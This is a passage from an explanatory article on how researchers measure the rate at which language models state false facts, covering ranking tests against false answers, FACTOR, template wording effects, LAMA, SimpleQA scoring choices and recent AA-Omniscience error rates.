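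Adding 99 more false answers lowers the score only from about 40% to 35%. A true answer that beats the strongest false answer also beats all the weaker ones, so if the search always found the strongest one first, adding more wouldn't lower the score at all. The score drops because the search is approximate, and a wider search sometimes finds a stronger false answer that a narrower one missed.

The 35% is much better than it looks, since a model that had no information about the subject would hardly ever rank the true answer above every false one among thousands of people or places. The 60% means that Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked answer of the right type was usually wrong, not that the model has false beliefs about 60% of facts, because for an obscure fact the top answer may score only slightly higher than many others.

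The 60% may also be somewhat too high. Ammar Khodja and colleagues assume that Wikidata contains every true fact, but it doesn't. If a person had two professions and Wikidata lists only one, the test may use the other as a false answer. A random draw would rarely pick it, but a search for the answers the model ranks as most plausible might well, particularly if the model has learned the fact.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures for easy and hard false answers. Each true answer was set against four false ones, so guessing is right 20% of the time. The easy false answers were picked at random from the other objects of the same relation. For the hard ones, the researchers wrote rules for each relation. For a capital, for example, the false answers include the country's largest other city, the capitals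 of neighbouring countries and cities with similar names. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed candidates under these rules, and the researchers checked that they were false.

An English base model with 572 million parameters chose the right answer for 68.8% of the 500 facts when the false answers were random and for 55.2% when they were hard. The 13.6-point difference comes from facts for which the model could rule out unrelated answers but not close ones. For example, someone with an Iranian name was probably born in an Iranian city, so a model can pick the right city from the name alone if the other four are spread around the world.

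The effect is larger where names reveal more about the answer. Oji and colleagues further trained the English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned a subject from the test. They then tested it in Persian on the facts it got right in English. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, it chose the right answer 55.2% of the time with random false answers and 25.0% with hard ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts. For globally famous subjects, accuracy fell from 48.7% to 41.5%.

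Even hard false answers leave some cues to the true one. A model of the same size trained only on Persian text scored 32.8% in English with hard false answers and 40.0% with random ones. Oji and colleagues use scores like these, rather than 20%, as the baseline for a model without the relevant knowledge.

A false answer that is hard to tell from the true one in a side-by-side comparison may be easy to reject on its own. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models to judge single statements as true or false. Some false statements contained a random entity of any type and others a more plausible one. In 59 of 80 comparisons between the two kinds, the models did equally well or better on the plausible ones. In English, for example, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 76.4% of the statements with a plausible false object and 66.8% of those with a random one. Park and colleagues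 suggest that nonsensical statements are too unlike the training text for the models to handle reliably. This matters less when a true and a false statement are compared, because the model only has to give the nonsensical one a lower probability.

### Answers that used to be true

Only about 1% of the facts in Wikidata have a former answer on record, so the temporal method made no difference on the general sample of 1,000 facts. Ammar Khodja and colleagues then drew another 1,000 facts, each with at least one former answer. On these, Min@1 for Pythia-6.9B was 0.17 lower when they put former answers first than when they used semantic ones, which means the model failed on 17 more facts out of every 100.

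Outdated answers are hard to tell from current ones because they aren't errors in the training text. A 2014 news report that calls Obama the president is correct, and decades of training text will contain many such reports. The prompt "The president of USA is" doesn't include a date, so completing it with "Obama" is false only if the sentence refers to the present.

Missing training data is unlikely to explain most of these failures. The Pythia models' training text runs to September 2020, only a few months before the date of the Wikidata copy (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*).

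In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of answers that used to be correct. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from 2010 to 2024, among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters scored the former holder above the new one in 53.0% to 54.4% of cases.

These rates are barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and many of the offices are probably obscure. To separate missing knowledge from a preference for the old answer, Hossain and colleagues added a date to the question and kept only the cases where the new holder's name then had an average probability of at least about 5% per token. Between 28.2% and 66.1% of cases met this threshold, depending on the model. Of those, 4.1% to 10.3% were clear conflicts, in which the model preferred the old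 name without a date and the new name with one.

Putting a short date before the original question made the model prefer the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts, which shows that the newer fact was available to it in those cases. However, the researchers had selected these conflicts because a similar date cue worked, and the conflicts make up at most 7% of the 8,746 changes. For most of the other false preferences, the experiment doesn't show that the model had learned the new name well enough to prefer it.

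Models also give outdated answers when they generate text. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave two OLMo2 base models 54 openings about 18 recurring events and changing titles, such as "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of". The models completed 4% of them with the answer that was current when their training text ended, 81% with an outdated answer, usually one that was correct a few years earlier, and 15% with an answer that had never been correct.

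### Agreement with human ratings

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested which method comes closest to human judgement, using existing ratings of GPT2-XL's knowledge of 210 facts. One group of people had prompted the model until it gave an answer of the right type, and a second group had marked the answers right or wrong. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of facts the same way and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

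| Method | Mean τ with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Another language model (GPT-3.5) as judge | 0.293 |
| Model-specific false answers | 0.282 |
| Probability of the true answer alone | 0.262 |
| Temporal and semantic false answers | 0.242 |
| Random false answers | 0.225 |

Harder false answers agreed better with the ratings, but all of these correlations are low. The ratings were also noisy, with only moderate agreement between raters (a kappa of 0.4). Model-specific false answers did better than plain probability, but by less than the results varied between the three subsets of facts that the researchers used for testing. The model-specific search has a clearer practical advantage, since about 15 false answers were enough to reach almost the best agreement, compared with about 130 random ones.

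### Badly worded templates

Plain probability was much more sensitive to faulty wording than comparison with model-specific false answers. Ammar Khodja and colleagues corrected 32 sentences with small flaws, such as a missing "the", and compared each method's scores before and after. The two sets of scores had a τ of 0.92 for model-specific false answers, 0.63 for plain probability and 0.58 for the language model as judge. A clumsy opening lowers the probability of every answer, true or false, so the order of the answers usually stays the same. With a pass-or-fail score like Min@*n*, one changed result out of 32 would produce a τ of about 0.92.

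That experiment covered only minor slips in English. Templates can produce much worse errors in other languages. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) found such errors in MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages. Its makers translated the templates and the names separately and then combined them. As a result, the Russian sentence about the birthplace of the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses a masculine verb for her. In Czech, the word for a capital city was translated as *kapitál*, which means financial capital.

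Semenov and Sennrich filled in the English templates first and had Google Translate translate the complete sentences. They tested Llama-2-7B on both versions with up to 50 false answers of the same type per fact, and counted how often the true answer came first:

| Language | Separate template and names | Whole sentence translated |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
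| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% |

In Indonesian, the false rate under this test fell from 45.3% to 21.4% without any change to the model. (The Chinese scores are close to the 2% that guessing would achieve, for reasons the researchers could not establish.)

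Wrong words seem to have lowered scores more than wrong grammar did. For sentences of the form "The capital of [X] is [Y]", the Czech score rose from 52% to 89% once the wrong word, *kapitál*, was replaced. Semenov and Sennrich attribute the gains in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which have little inflection, mainly to better translations of the relation. They also looked separately at facts about where women were born and died, for which the Slavic templates always had the verb in the wrong gender. Google Translate corrected most of the verbs, and the score rose from 37.5% to 59.1% in Czech, but it hardly changed in Russian and fell in Ukrainian and Croatian.

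Some of the improvement came from added hints rather than corrected mistakes. Google Translate sometimes added a clarification that the template lacked, for instance that *The Pianist* is a film. When ChatGPT translated the sentences under instructions to keep to the names it was given, the gains were smaller, and the Croatian score fell to 65.3%. The scoring may also have helped the true answers, because the researchers accepted them in inflected forms as well as the dictionary form but do not describe doing the same for the false answers.

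These results also make the language gaps in the LLaMA-33B test harder to interpret. Schott and colleagues justified using machine translation by citing an earlier finding that manual and machine translations gave similar scores. That finding came from the MLAMA project, whose makers had corrected templates by hand in only three languages. Some of the 29-point gap between English and Serbian may therefore reflect the quality of the Serbian sentences.

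### One fact with three false answers

Suppose a model trained on text up to 2020 gets the opening "The president of USA is", and the correct answer is Donald Trump. The probabilities here are invented. The model gives "Donald Trump" 0.030, "Donald J. Trump" 0.004 and "Trump" 0.006, so the true answer has a plausibility of 0.040. It gives "Barack Obama" 0.045 and "Obama" 0.005, which add up to 0.050.

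| False answer | How a researcher might find it | Plausibility | True ÷ false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo Heermann | random | 0.000000002 | 20,000,000 | pass |
| Barron Trump | semantic | 0.00001 | 4,000 | pass |
| Barack Obama | temporal or model-specific | 0.050 | 0.8 | fail |

With all three false answers, Avg@3 is 0.67 and Min@3 is 0. The average plausibility of the false answers is about 0.0167, so the CKA score is 0.040/0.0167 = 2.4, which passes easily.

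The comparison with Heermann tests whether the model associates the American presidency more with Donald Trump than with a violinist who died in 1935. A model could pass if it had learned only that Trump is a famous American. The comparison with Barron Trump is stricter because the two men share a surname, but a model can still pass if it has merely seen "Donald Trump" far more often. Only the comparison with Obama tests whether the model ranks the current president above the previous one. Obama is also the false answer this model ranks highest, so the same comparison shows whether it ranks the true answer above every other person it could name.

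## True sentences against altered copies of them

In 2023 Muhlgay and colleagues introduced FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation), which takes whole sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and expert answers and uses a language model to make a false version of each. Templates, by contrast, produce sentences that few people would write, such as "The president of USA is Donald Trump", and cover only facts that fit into a subject-relation-object triple. Muhlgay and colleagues also had two models continue the same texts freely, so their results relate a model's preference for false sentences to the false statements it writes.

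### How FACTOR makes a false sentence

For each document, the researchers picked one sentence of at least ten words and kept everything before it as the opening. According to the opening in the paper's example, a man named Donne became the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The sentence they picked is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985."

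InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, then wrote several false versions. It had to name each change before writing out the new sentence, which kept the changes small. Muhlgay and colleagues asked for five types of error:

| Type | What changes | In the Nauru sentence | Share of checked Wikipedia alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | a person, place or thing | he became Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | 42.8% |
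| Predicate | the verb | he declined the position | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | time, place or manner | 1987 instead of 1985 | 24.2% |
| Coreference | whom a pronoun refers to | "she" instead of "he" | 4.4% |
| Link | the order or cause of events | "before" instead of "after" | 3.2% |

The researchers then ran the false versions through two filters. The first used a model trained to detect whether one text contradicts another, and kept an alteration if the model gave a contradiction a probability above 60%. They lowered this limit to 30% for pronoun changes because the stricter one removed 87.5% of them. The second filter used GPT-2 to remove clumsy sentences. The researchers kept three of the remaining false versions per sentence, of different types where possible.

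The method produced 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from Reuters news and 236 from expert answers. None of the source documents were in the training text of the models tested.

Muhlgay and colleagues checked 414 of the Wikipedia alterations by hand and found that 97.6% were false, 94.0% were fluent and 87.4% were self-consistent. Each item has three alterations, so the error rates per item are higher. If the faults are independent, about 7% of items contain an alteration that isn't false, and a model could fail those items without being wrong about anything. On the same assumption, about a third contain an alteration that contradicts itself, such as one in which a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, which a model can reject without knowing anything about the couple.

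The opening can also reveal the answer. It states that Donne became Queen's Representative in 1982, so a careful reader would reject the entity version of the Nauru sentence, and an earlier "he" would rule out "she". The changed year is a better test of knowledge because the quoted opening doesn't contain the answer.

### The scoring rule

A model reads the opening and scores each of the four completions by its mean log-probability per token. It passes if the true sentence scores highest. The best results in 2023 were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers, compared with 25% by chance. A false completion therefore scored highest in 42.0%, 31.9% and 44.1% of cases. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that news scores were higher because an article's opening often helps to identify the true continuation.

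Averaging over tokens can favour a less probable text, as it did with "Marseille" over "Paris", so a model can fail an item on FACTOR without giving the false sentence a higher total probability. For example, replacing "became" with "declined the position of" adds three tokens, and if these are easy to predict, they can raise the false sentence's per-token average while lowering its total probability. Such cases are probably uncommon, since most alterations are small.

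### What the GPT-2 filter may do

The fluency filter may have made the test harder. It used the smallest GPT-2 model and removed an altered sentence if its mean log-probability was at least 0.2 below the original's. If both sentences had 16 tokens, the altered one was removed when GPT-2 gave it a probability at least 25 times lower. The filter kept every altered sentence that GPT-2 scored higher than the true one.

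Suppose GPT-2 scores half of the alterations above the original and half below, and half of the lower ones fall outside the margin. The filter then removes a quarter of all alterations, and two-thirds of the remaining ones score above the original. GPT-2's success rate in one-to-one comparisons drops from 50% to 33%, although the model has not changed. Other models' scores would also drop, to the extent that their probabilities resemble GPT-2's, so a model with no knowledge of the facts could score below 25%.

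The filter may also remove false versions of facts that GPT-2 had learned well, since GPT-2 would give those versions a low probability. This effect is limited because GPT-2 scored the sentences without their openings, so it had no information about who "he" was in the Nauru sentence. The effect could be larger for sentences that name their subject.

Both effects would raise the false rate, particularly for the GPT-2 models that Muhlgay and colleagues tested. Some filtering was still necessary, because a model can score an ungrammatical sentence lower without having learned the fact. The paper doesn't compare scores with and without the filter, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

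### Disagreement with perplexity

Models with lower perplexity on Wikipedia generally scored higher on FACTOR, but GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B were an exception. GPT-J-6B had the lower perplexity (7.4 against 7.6) but scored 53.5%, compared with 57.7% for OPT-66B. The difference is about 126 of the 2,994 items, more than sampling error would explain.

Muhlgay and colleagues give a second, weaker example. GPT-Neo-2.7B had a clearly lower perplexity than OPT-2.7B (9.0 versus 10.1), but the two models effectively tied on FACTOR. GPT-Neo scored 46.3% and OPT scored 46.6%, a difference of about nine items.

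### From preference to assertion

GPT-J and OPT-66B were a useful pair for testing whether a model's preferences predict what it writes, because their perplexities were so similar. For each fact, Muhlgay and colleagues took the true sentence and one altered version, and kept only the text before the point where they differed. In the example where Donne "declined" the judgeship, the model would receive the opening and the words "After completing his term, he", and write the rest. The researchers then marked the text as true, false or neutral on whether Donne became Chief Justice.

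Each model wrote three texts for each of 200 facts, 100 on which it had preferred the true sentence and 100 on which it had preferred the false one. This made 1,200 texts, but the researchers discarded 14.5% of the samples because of formatting errors or because the altered sentence didn't contradict the original.

| Model | Sentence it preferred | Neutral | True | False | True, leaving out neutral texts |
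|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | true | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | false | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |
| OPT-66B | true | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | false | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |

More than half of the texts were neutral overall, and the last column leaves them out. Among the relevant texts, OPT-66B made a true claim 46.6% of the time when it had preferred the true sentence and 4.6% of the time when it had not. The 4.6% is only about five texts, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Preferring the false sentence was therefore a strong sign that the model would get the fact wrong if it addressed it.

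The link looks weaker when the neutral texts are included. When OPT-66B preferred the false sentence, 42.8% of its texts contained a false claim, compared with 24.5% when it preferred the true one. For GPT-J the figures were 45.8% and 26.3%. Both models were about 1.7 times as likely to assert something false when they had preferred the false sentence.

Even when the models preferred the true sentence, 53.4% of OPT-66B's relevant texts and 70.0% of GPT-J's were false. The paper's overall averages imply that each model preferred the true sentence in roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of all pairs. Averaged over all pairs, however, only 38.8% of OPT-66B's relevant texts and 24.8% of GPT-J's were true. On these facts, the models thus asserted falsehoods much more often than they preferred them.

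A model can prefer a true sentence to its altered copy and still often write a false one, because the comparison includes only one false version, while a model that writes freely can choose among many. Suppose a model gives 1985, the correct year of Donne's appointment, a probability of 0.20, gives 1987, the year in the altered copy, a probability of 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.70 over other years. It prefers 1985 to 1987 by two to one, but when it samples a year, it writes a wrong one four times out of five.

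Sampling would cause some disagreement even if the model could write only the two years in the test. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how language models misgender people, derives the probability that a sampled answer differs from the preferred one. This probability is at least 1 minus the preferred option's share of the options' total probability. With probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, the minimum is 1 − 0.20/0.30, or one in three. The study also attributes disagreement to fixed sentences, which may continue after the tested word in a way the model would rarely write. FACTOR's scores include those later words.

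In extreme cases, a model may never write a correct answer that it can recognise. Gekhman and colleagues found questions for which 1,000 samples contained no correct answer, although the model ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one. Less extreme cases are common. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) counts a wrong answer to an open question as a "near miss" if the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings when the same question is multiple choice. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 52% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

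### FACTOR on later models

Researchers soon used FACTOR to evaluate new ways of generating text. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adjusted a model's token probabilities by comparing its last layer with an earlier one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges mostly in the later layers. This raised LLaMA-7B's score on the Wikipedia items from 58.6% to 62.2% without changing the model's parameters.

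The same adjustment can also lower the score. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026), the adjustment raised Llama-3.1-8B's Wikipedia score from 63.9% to 67.4% but cut Gemma-2-2B's from 52.4% to 40.4%. A false rate therefore depends on both the model and how its probabilities are calculated.

Models' unadjusted scores also rank them differently on FACTOR's Wikipedia and news tests. LLaMA-65B, from 2023, scored 72.1% on Wikipedia and 62.8% on news, while the newer and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.9% on Wikipedia and 75.6% on news. Llama-3.1-8B may have done better on news because its training text included the news articles or later reports of the same events. The 2023 researchers could rule this out for the models they tested, but doing so becomes harder with each new model.

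Neither study had the models write their own continuations of FACTOR's openings. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that their results, which come from ranking sentences, may not apply when models write freely, so the evidence that a model's preferences on FACTOR predict what it asserts still comes from GPT-J and OPT-66B.

### The same questions, ranked and written

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models by both methods on the same 866 questions. The questions come from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, and the model has to answer as a writer of a given time and place would. One question is what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. The correct answer is Duke of Anjou, and the false answers include Governor of Granada.

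In the likelihood test, a model is right if it gives the authentic answer the highest probability per token. In the writing test, it composes its own answer, and a Claude model compares this with the authentic one or, on harder questions, with several true and false answers. These are the scores of four models on two kinds of question:

| Model | Missing text: likelihood | Missing text: writing | Knowledge: likelihood | Knowledge: writing |
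|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 13B, base | 39.5 | 1.5 | 44.0 | 20.3 |
| Talkie 13B, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 7.3 | 37.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 19.1 | 38.0 | 50.2 |

(The writing scores for Qwen2.5-72B are from its instruction-tuned version.)

Talkie's developers trained it only on text written before 1930. Its base version had the best likelihood scores of all the models tested but the lowest scores in the table for written answers. On the knowledge questions, it was 6 points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B by likelihood and 30 points behind in written answers. Its written answers scored low partly because a base model hasn't been trained to follow the instructions that come with each question. GPT-6 Astra, for which Underwood and colleagues have no likelihood score, scored 96.1 on the knowledge questions with written answers.

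The Qwen models' likelihood scores on missing text are very low, and can be worse than guessing, because of style. The authentic answers there are long enough for their old-fashioned wording to lower their probability, so a modern-sounding false answer may get a higher one. For example, an 1888 medical textbook calls the "ventricular stroke" the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model called the heart's contraction the "primary driver". A model that gives the second wording a higher probability doesn't necessarily have a false belief about the heart.

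The results depended on the type of false answer. On 346 of the harder questions, false answers written by language models scored higher than the authentic answer 55% of the time in the likelihood test, while negations of the authentic answer did so only 17% of the time. A negation can keep most of the original wording, so style has less influence. FACTOR has the same advantage, because InstructGPT changed only a few words of each sentence. In the writing test, the judge preferred the negations to the models' own answers 44% of the time, and preferred the false answers written by language models 35% of the time.

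Likelihood tests can give a model a lower score than tests of written answers, although the FACTOR experiment might suggest the opposite. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models consistently scored much lower by likelihood than when they wrote out an answer on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. In some of the writing conditions, the models could reason before answering, which a likelihood test doesn't allow.

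Underwood and colleagues also showed each model its own answers that had scored below half marks in the writing test, each next to the authentic answer. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, so they could usually recognise a better answer than their own.

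## Open questions: how often the answer is false

To measure how often a model asserts something false, researchers have to let it write its own answers. They no longer need to choose a false alternative, but they do need to mark the answers, and small decisions about marking have large effects. On one current test, one model's wrong answers give an error rate of 12% when divided by all the questions, or 57% when divided by only the questions it didn't get right.

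### LAMA and the first results for BERT

When Petroni and colleagues built LAMA in 2019, the leading models could fill a gap in a sentence but were poor at writing answers. For each gap, the models ranked about 21,000 words shared by their vocabularies, and a fact counted as known if the right word came first. LAMA is closer to an open question than to a comparison of two sentences, because the right word has to rank above every other word and not only a few that a researcher picked. Every answer was a single token, which ruled out names like "New York".

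These are the results for BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. The last column shows the score of a simple program that always gives the most common answer for the relation:

| Facts | Number | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths (Google-RE) | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Wikidata facts (T-REx), all | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| – one object per subject and vice versa | 937 | 74.5% | 1.8% |
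| – many subjects share an object | 20,006 | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| – several objects per subject | 13,096 | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| Common sense (ConceptNet) | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% |

On the Wikidata facts, BERT-large did almost as well as a conventional program (33.8%) that extracted the facts from matching Wikipedia sentences. It was good at one-to-one relations like "capital of", but barely beat the simple program when a subject had several right answers.

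The T-REx result can be read as a false rate of 67.7%, but many of these errors were narrow. The right word was among the top ten about 60% of the time and among the top 100 about 80%. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave "Rome" and the correct answer, "Florence", the same probability to within rounding, about 17% each. The item counted as an error because "Rome" ranked first.

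### Right answers marked wrong

Petroni and colleagues listed BERT-large's top five words for 23 randomly picked T-REx facts. The top word matched the reference answer for eight of them. At least three of the other 15 answers were not false. The model completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" (74% probability) instead of "dog" (9%), and named an Australian politician's party as "Labour" instead of "Labor". It also correctly said that Kenya has diplomatic relations with India, but the reference answer was Uganda. The scoring ignored other correct answers if the dataset listed them, so India counted against the model only if the dataset omitted it. Other answers were plainly wrong, such as IBM as the developer of Oracle's Java software.

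Longer answers cause more trouble. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced a test named SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One of its questions asks for the day, month and year when a Carrie Underwood album was certified Gold, and the reference is "October 23, 2018". Exact match and F1 would treat possible answers to such questions as follows:

| Reference | Answer | True? | Exact match | F1 |
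|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2018 | 23 October 2018 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| October 23, 2018 | October 23, 2017 | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| Hyung Won Chung | Hyungwon Chung | yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| Paris | not Paris | no | 0 | 0.67 |
| Paris | I don't know | no claim | 0 | 0 |

F1 gives the date with the wrong year a higher score than the right name with a missing space, which gets 0.4, the same as "Mexico City" for "New York City". This is a serious problem for F1 because about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Exact match gives all five answers a zero, so when T5-base scored one exact match in 158, the other 157 items could have been any mixture of these cases.

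Most recent tests therefore use a second language model as the grader. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests models on recent news, instructs its grader to accept different spellings of a name and reasonable rounding. If the reference is 120k, "124k" and "115k" count as right and "113k" counts as wrong. The grader can also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

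### Guesses marked right

The opposite error occurs when a model gives the right answer without having learned the fact. *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates this with French actors. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French. But it was wrong about three other native French speakers, answering Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad. BERT seems to have guessed from the sound of each name and happened to be right about Marais.

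The same reasoning applies to the wrong answers. BERT wrongly preferred "Italian" as Ceccaldi's native language, but this is poor evidence that it had learned a false statement about him from its training text. It had probably learned nothing on the subject, and the test required an answer.

Poerner and colleagues removed the facts that were easiest to guess. One filter deleted items whose subject contained the answer, such as the Fiat Multipla, produced by Fiat. This removed 81% of the facts about manufacturers. A second filter prompted BERT for the language in which each part of a person's name was common, and deleted the fact if the right answer was among its top three predictions. BERT's average score fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The fall doesn't show exactly how many answers were guesses, because BERT may also have learned some of the deleted facts.

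A model's confidence can help to separate guesses from knowledge. BERT-base got the birthplace right for 439 of 2,937 people in LAMA, and Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023), in *Selective-LAMA*, found that just three words made up more than half of its 2,498 wrong answers. The model was apparently falling back on a few common cities. They let the system answer "don't know" whenever its confidence was below a threshold, and measured two quantities:

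$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{all questions}},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers risk if the confidence is informative. Yoshikawa and Okazaki averaged the risk over all levels of coverage. BERT-base was slightly more accurate on the languages that people used (65.0%) than on capitals (62.1%), but its average risk was higher for languages (0.278) than for capitals (0.121).

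The ten most confident answers about capitals were all correct, each with a probability above 99%, but four of the ten most confident answers about languages didn't match the reference. One of the four was Arabic for the boxer Muhammad Ali, with a probability of 56%, which looks like another guess based on his name. Another was Cantonese where the reference was Chinese, which is hardly an error. Five languages accounted for 78% of BERT's answers to the language questions, so a model could score well by guessing among them.

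### Right, wrong and declined

LAMA didn't let models leave a question unanswered. Chatbots often do this, so SimpleQA (2024) sorts answers into three groups. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge such as "I am not totally sure". Anything else, including "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

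These groups allow several error rates. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Declined | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 33% | 50% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 25% |

Model B makes fewer false assertions in total because it declines to answer more often. But when it does answer, it is wrong half the time, while model A is wrong a third of the time. A single answer from model A therefore deserves more trust than one from model B. The last row shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, and model B again looks much better on this measure.

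Wei and colleagues' results include a real case of this reversal. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and got 60.8% of all questions wrong, while Claude 3 Sonnet declined 75% and got 19.3% of all questions wrong. Of the questions each model attempted, however, Claude 3 Sonnet got 77% wrong and GPT-4o about 61%.

A single score requires a decision about how much to penalize wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest one point for a right answer, none for declining, and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong answer. With *p* = 1, model A scores 30 and model B scores 0. With *p* = 9, they score −210 and −160, so model B ranks higher. The ranking switches at *p* = 4. A penalty of 9 makes sense if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. To get a positive score with that penalty, a model must be right in more than 90% of its attempts, and the models tested in 2024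 were all well below that level.

SimpleQA's error rates are high by design, because its question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o's 60.8% error rate therefore applies to hard questions about obscure details, not to questions in general. About 3% of the questions have faults, such as two right answers or reliable sources that disagree.

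### Current error rates without search

The most complete current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones. Models get no search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The grader has a fourth category, "partially correct", for answers that are true but not precise enough. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct.

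The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen quickly since then. The table gives figures for some of the leading models, and the share of wrong answers follows from the other two columns:

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
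|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| Earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 |

The last row is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, which dropped questions most models could answer. The middle rows are from earlier editions, one in which GPT-5.5 had the most right answers and one from after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 44. Because the newest questions are harder, the improvement is probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

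Claude Fable 5.2 gave a definite answer to about 91% of the questions, and about 13% of those answers were wrong. A year earlier, 46% of Claude 4.1 Opus's definite answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right ("hallucination" is the usual word for a fluent false statement by a language model). It is the last row of the 100-question example. For Claude Fable 5.2 it works out at about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a model with under two billion parameters, has the third lowest, 8%. A model that small can't have learned most of the facts in the test, so its rate is presumably low because it declines most of the questions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for right answers and 15th on this measure.

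The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get right, but it is easy to misread as the share among all answers. Another newsletter article, *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, makes this mistake about Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It gives an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which agrees with the published score of 13 apart from rounding.

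There are fewer recent figures for short questions on general topics. SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected version of SimpleQA, tests what models can recall. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% of it right in April 2026, and the other 29.8% of its answers were either wrong or declined. On a separate test in 12 languages, with questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time.

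### FactNet's test by type of fact and language

A single average hides large differences between kinds of facts. The researchers behind *FactNet* asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B about 2,000 Wikidata facts, such as when Albert Einstein was born, without giving them any documents to consult. The facts fell into four types of equal size. For English, GPT-4o's answers were false at these rates:

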